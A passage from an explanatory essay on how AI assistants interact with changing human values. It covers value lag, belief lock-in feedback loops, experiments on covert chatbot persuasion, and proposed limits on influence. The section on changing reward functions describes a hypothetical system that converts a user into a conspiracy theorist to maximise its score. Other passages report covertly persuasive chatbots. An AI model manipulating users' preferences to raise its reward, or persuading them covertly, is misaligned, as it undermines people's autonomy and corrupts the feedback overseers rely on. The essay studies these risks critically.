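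Change can also be for the worse. If people need Spanish to find work or see a doctor, the model could classify a household that still speaks Mixtec as poorly adapted. The researchers acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that a stronger tie to past values might then protect people. A lag is therefore not always a problem. The worrying part is what the assistant causes, which is 0.4 of the 0.5 in the worked example, because neither the household nor its community chose it.

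The model also leaves out most of what an assistant could do to help. Its assistant only remembers, so more influence always means more lag, and the best α is as close to zero as possible. The equations have no term for an assistant that brings the daughter closer to current conditions by telling her about the 2023 court ruling.

### When everyone learns from the same system

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a different danger, which arises when many people both teach one AI system and learn from it. In its mathematical model, a group tries to estimate an unknown number. Each user takes measurements and tells the system the result and how confident they are in it. The system combines these reports into its own estimate and sends it back. Users treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they said earlier, so they count the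 same evidence repeatedly.

Let *N* be the number of users plus the one AI system, λ₁ how much the system trusts each user, and λ₂ how much each user trusts the system. (Neither is the update rate λ above.) When a user reports a belief, the system gives it a weight of λ₁, and each of the *N* − 1 users then gives the system's reply a weight of λ₂. Over a full round trip, the group's shared confidence is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, early mistakes grow faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right answer.

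With 100 users, the threshold is reached when both kinds of trust are 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. With a million users, trust of 0.001 each way is enough. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the system averages its users, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), and the threshold depends only on λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the system more than they trust themselves. So whether the theorem applies to a real chatbot depends on both how its developer combines feedback and how much people trust it.

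The researchers also used the language model GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people and an authority for them to consult on four topics from a Reddit debate forum. In each round, the authority read everyone's beliefs and gave a combined view, and the simulated people then revised their own. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. On one of them, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, two camps became a single tight cluster after 200 rounds. This shows that this feedback loop can remove disagreement among copies of a language model that are told how much to trust an authority. Real people also have their own experience, and some have relatives who rarely change their minds.

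The researchers looked for evidence from real use in about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' messages, focusing on those about morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three switches to a newer version that they could test, though for one switch the result depended on the measure.

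The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and aren't certain why the drops happened. People may type a narrower range of messages because they have learned what a chatbot is good at, even if their beliefs haven't changed.

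### How strongly does AI move opinion?

Both models require an estimate of how much AI influences its users. The best evidence on everyday use is about politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

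The covert arguments increased support for the chatbot's side by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The open conversation increased it by 21 points, measured right after the chat. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open one.

Much of the difference arose because basic income rarely came up in the covert group's conversations. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of them, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more often. But people with more openings for the subject weren't more persuaded, so brief mentions also seem to have little persuasive effect. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

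Someone who asks about a custom has already raised the subject, so the first obstacle disappears. In an earlier part of the same experiment, which is closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and gave some of them a version that presented social media more positively. The opinions of those given this version moved by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later, compared with an initial 0.36 for the open conversation about basic income. A student who has never laid a Chuseok table may be even easier to influence, because they have no earlier opinion to defend.

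Other experiments confirm that deliberate persuasion by AI works. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short persuasive conversations caused lasting changes in people's moral judgements, largely without their noticing.

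These studies measure how far AI can push people towards a new view, while the assistant in Tomašev and colleagues' model pulls people back to what they valued before. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* comes closer to testing whether AI can reinforce what people already think. Its chatbots tried to strengthen or weaken participants' stated views. People became less confident in their views, for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence of strengthening.

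That is some reason to expect a small α, at least for political arguments. The worked example and the paper's default settings both set α at twice *w*, so the assistant's pull is twice that of all the conditions of the user's life combined. This seems too strong for a chatbot that nobody asked for advice. But an assistant can slow change without arguing. If it orders the same holiday food as last year every autumn, a family may keep laying all five rows for years after it would otherwise have stopped.

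### When the target moves towards the system

An AI system that kept up perfectly with people's values could still be a problem, because it may have changed them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one, he hates it and the system loses 100 points. But he then becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives the system 100 points each time it shows him more. Over three or more steps, converting Bob earns a higher total score than leaving him alone, so a system that maximises its total score would convert him.

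If the developer instead fixes Bob's original preferences as the goal, the result depends on when the system first learned them. A system that learned them after Bob had become a conspiracy theorist would work to keep him one, even if he later had doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because the converted Bob will ask it to continue.

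Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this kind of change "performative target shift", in which a system's actions alter the preferences and values by which people will later judge it. This can happen even when the system isn't trying to manipulate anyone. Suppose a developer updates an AI tutor using learners' ratings. Learners whom the tutor taught to point the fish east will rate "east" as correct, so the tutor's scores will rise even as the great-uncle's version disappears.

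To separate this from ordinary change, a developer would have to know how people's values would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues examine eight possible goals, some of which include such a comparison, but none of the eight works in every case. Some reward influence that people wouldn't want, and others are so cautious that the system can hardly do anything. One cautious goal allows a policy only if every version of Bob would like it at least as much as having no AI. Since the two Bobs want opposite things, the system has to do nothing.

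### Updating more often, or for more groups

The simplest response to changing values is to update the system more often. In the worked example, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the lag from 0.5 to 0.2. But new survey data on values arrive only every few years, so a developer who wants faster updates has to rely mostly on users' conversations and ratings. These overrepresent heavy users and already reflect the system's influence.

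Some apparent changes in people's values may not mean much. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied people's answers to moral dilemmas over time and found that some participants came to consider fewer factors. An AI may need to respond differently to someone who has reconsidered a dilemma than to someone who has started to ignore part of it. Tomašev and colleagues add that updating a system very quickly could make it swing back and forth.

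Similarly, the 2003 UNESCO Convention on safeguarding heritage requires states to update their inventories regularly, because practices change. An out-of-date inventory does limited damage, though, because few families consult one when they practise a tradition. A chatbot learns from the same people it teaches, so updating it faster can also spread its own mistakes faster.

A developer could also keep several models of value, such as one for each school of law or branch of a tradition. This avoids a problem that Tomašev and colleagues found with a single fixed constitution. Suppose two communities' values are at +1 and −1, a constitution is at 0, and the constitution influences each assistant as strongly as its user does. With the other figures from the worked example, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if their members never meet. If conditions also drifted, people's values would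 move only half as fast as the conditions while the constitution stayed the same. Companies do revise these documents, as OpenAI did in October 2026.

Separate models also have drawbacks. Qiu and colleagues warn that fitting a system to each user only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. A small community also produces few conversations to learn from, so its model might update more slowly. If its λ were 0.01 instead of 0.05, its lag would be 2.1 instead of 0.5, and communities with the least text would have the most outdated models.

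This response borrows from how heritage workers record several versions of a practice and note who follows each one. That works because two families can point the fish in opposite directions without bothering each other. But values often concern how people treat one another. If parents want a chatbot's help in pressuring their daughter into a marriage, the developer can't follow both their model of value and hers.

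### A fair procedure

If no set of values is both accepted and stable, a developer could seek agreement on how to choose values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the true moral principles. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) takes this further and objects to two common goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that neither goal gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties, or justifies the system's behaviour to all of them. They want fair processes to produce the principles instead.

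A procedure suits changing values because people can repeat it as those values shift, without having to predict the direction. It also answers a complaint about current methods. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourced opinions, training on human ratings and written constitutions all lack the political legitimacy to settle morally controversial questions. This account of their argument comes from a summary by the research group MINT (2025).

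Researchers have tested one part of such a procedure, the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment from political philosophy in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold under them. In Nautilus, a team of philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers describes five studies of it with 2,508 people. A Korean family could use it to decide what a shared assistant should say about the rite, with everyone choosing as if they might turn out to be the eldest son, the youngest daughter or the aunt who does the frying. The team points out that developers would have to collect people's views repeatedly.

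Großmann finds this approach more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but the new problem may be easier, because people who will never agree on who should lead a rite might still agree that the daughters should have a vote.

The heritage parallel is living customary law, which a community can change for itself. The Valoyi had a royal council that most people recognised and judges who could overrule it, but the users of a worldwide chatbot have no such council and no court with authority over all of them. A company would have to choose the participants itself, and many of them would already have discussed their views with its chatbot. A local system, such as a tutor for one craft, is much closer to the Valoyi case because its developer can at least find out who the tradition's bearers are.

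### Limits on influence

A developer can also limit how far a system may change people. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so developers should treat alignment as governing how AI affects that process. Their proposed safeguards include limits on the total change a system may cause and on the change at each step.

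Tomašev and colleagues suggest a more flexible version, in which the assistant reduces its influence, α, when a user is far from current conditions and also updates its picture faster. In their simulation, lowering α alone wasn't enough, because the assistant's picture stayed out of date and pulled users back once its influence returned. Their rule also requires the assistant to know *E*, which nobody can tell it when a tradition is contested.

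A limit on total change avoids that question, but the developer has to measure the change. That means comparing users with similar people who don't use the system, or who use a version without the relevant feature, much as Velez and colleagues did. A limit for each person could also miss an effect on a whole society, because a shift of one percentage point is hard to notice in a family but amounts to 100,000 votes among ten million voters.

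UNESCO's eighth Ethical Principle contains a similar idea if it is read as a limit on outsiders. But an official can leave a festival alone, while an AI tutor can't teach its pupils without influencing them. A strict limit would also treat welcome and unwelcome influence alike. A chatbot that tells the daughter about the court ruling may well change her mind about who should lead, and she would probably be glad it did.

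It makes more sense to limit influence that users haven't asked for. If the daughter asks about the rite, the assistant can give her the ruling, the custom and the objections to it, even if this changes her view completely. But it shouldn't keep bringing up the rite when she later asks about train tickets. A developer can enforce that rule without deciding who ought to lead the rite, and outside auditors could check it by comparing the system's answers to ordinary questions over time. This limit should come before faster updating, because otherwise a system that updates quickly will learn from the changes it has caused and treat them as what people wanted.
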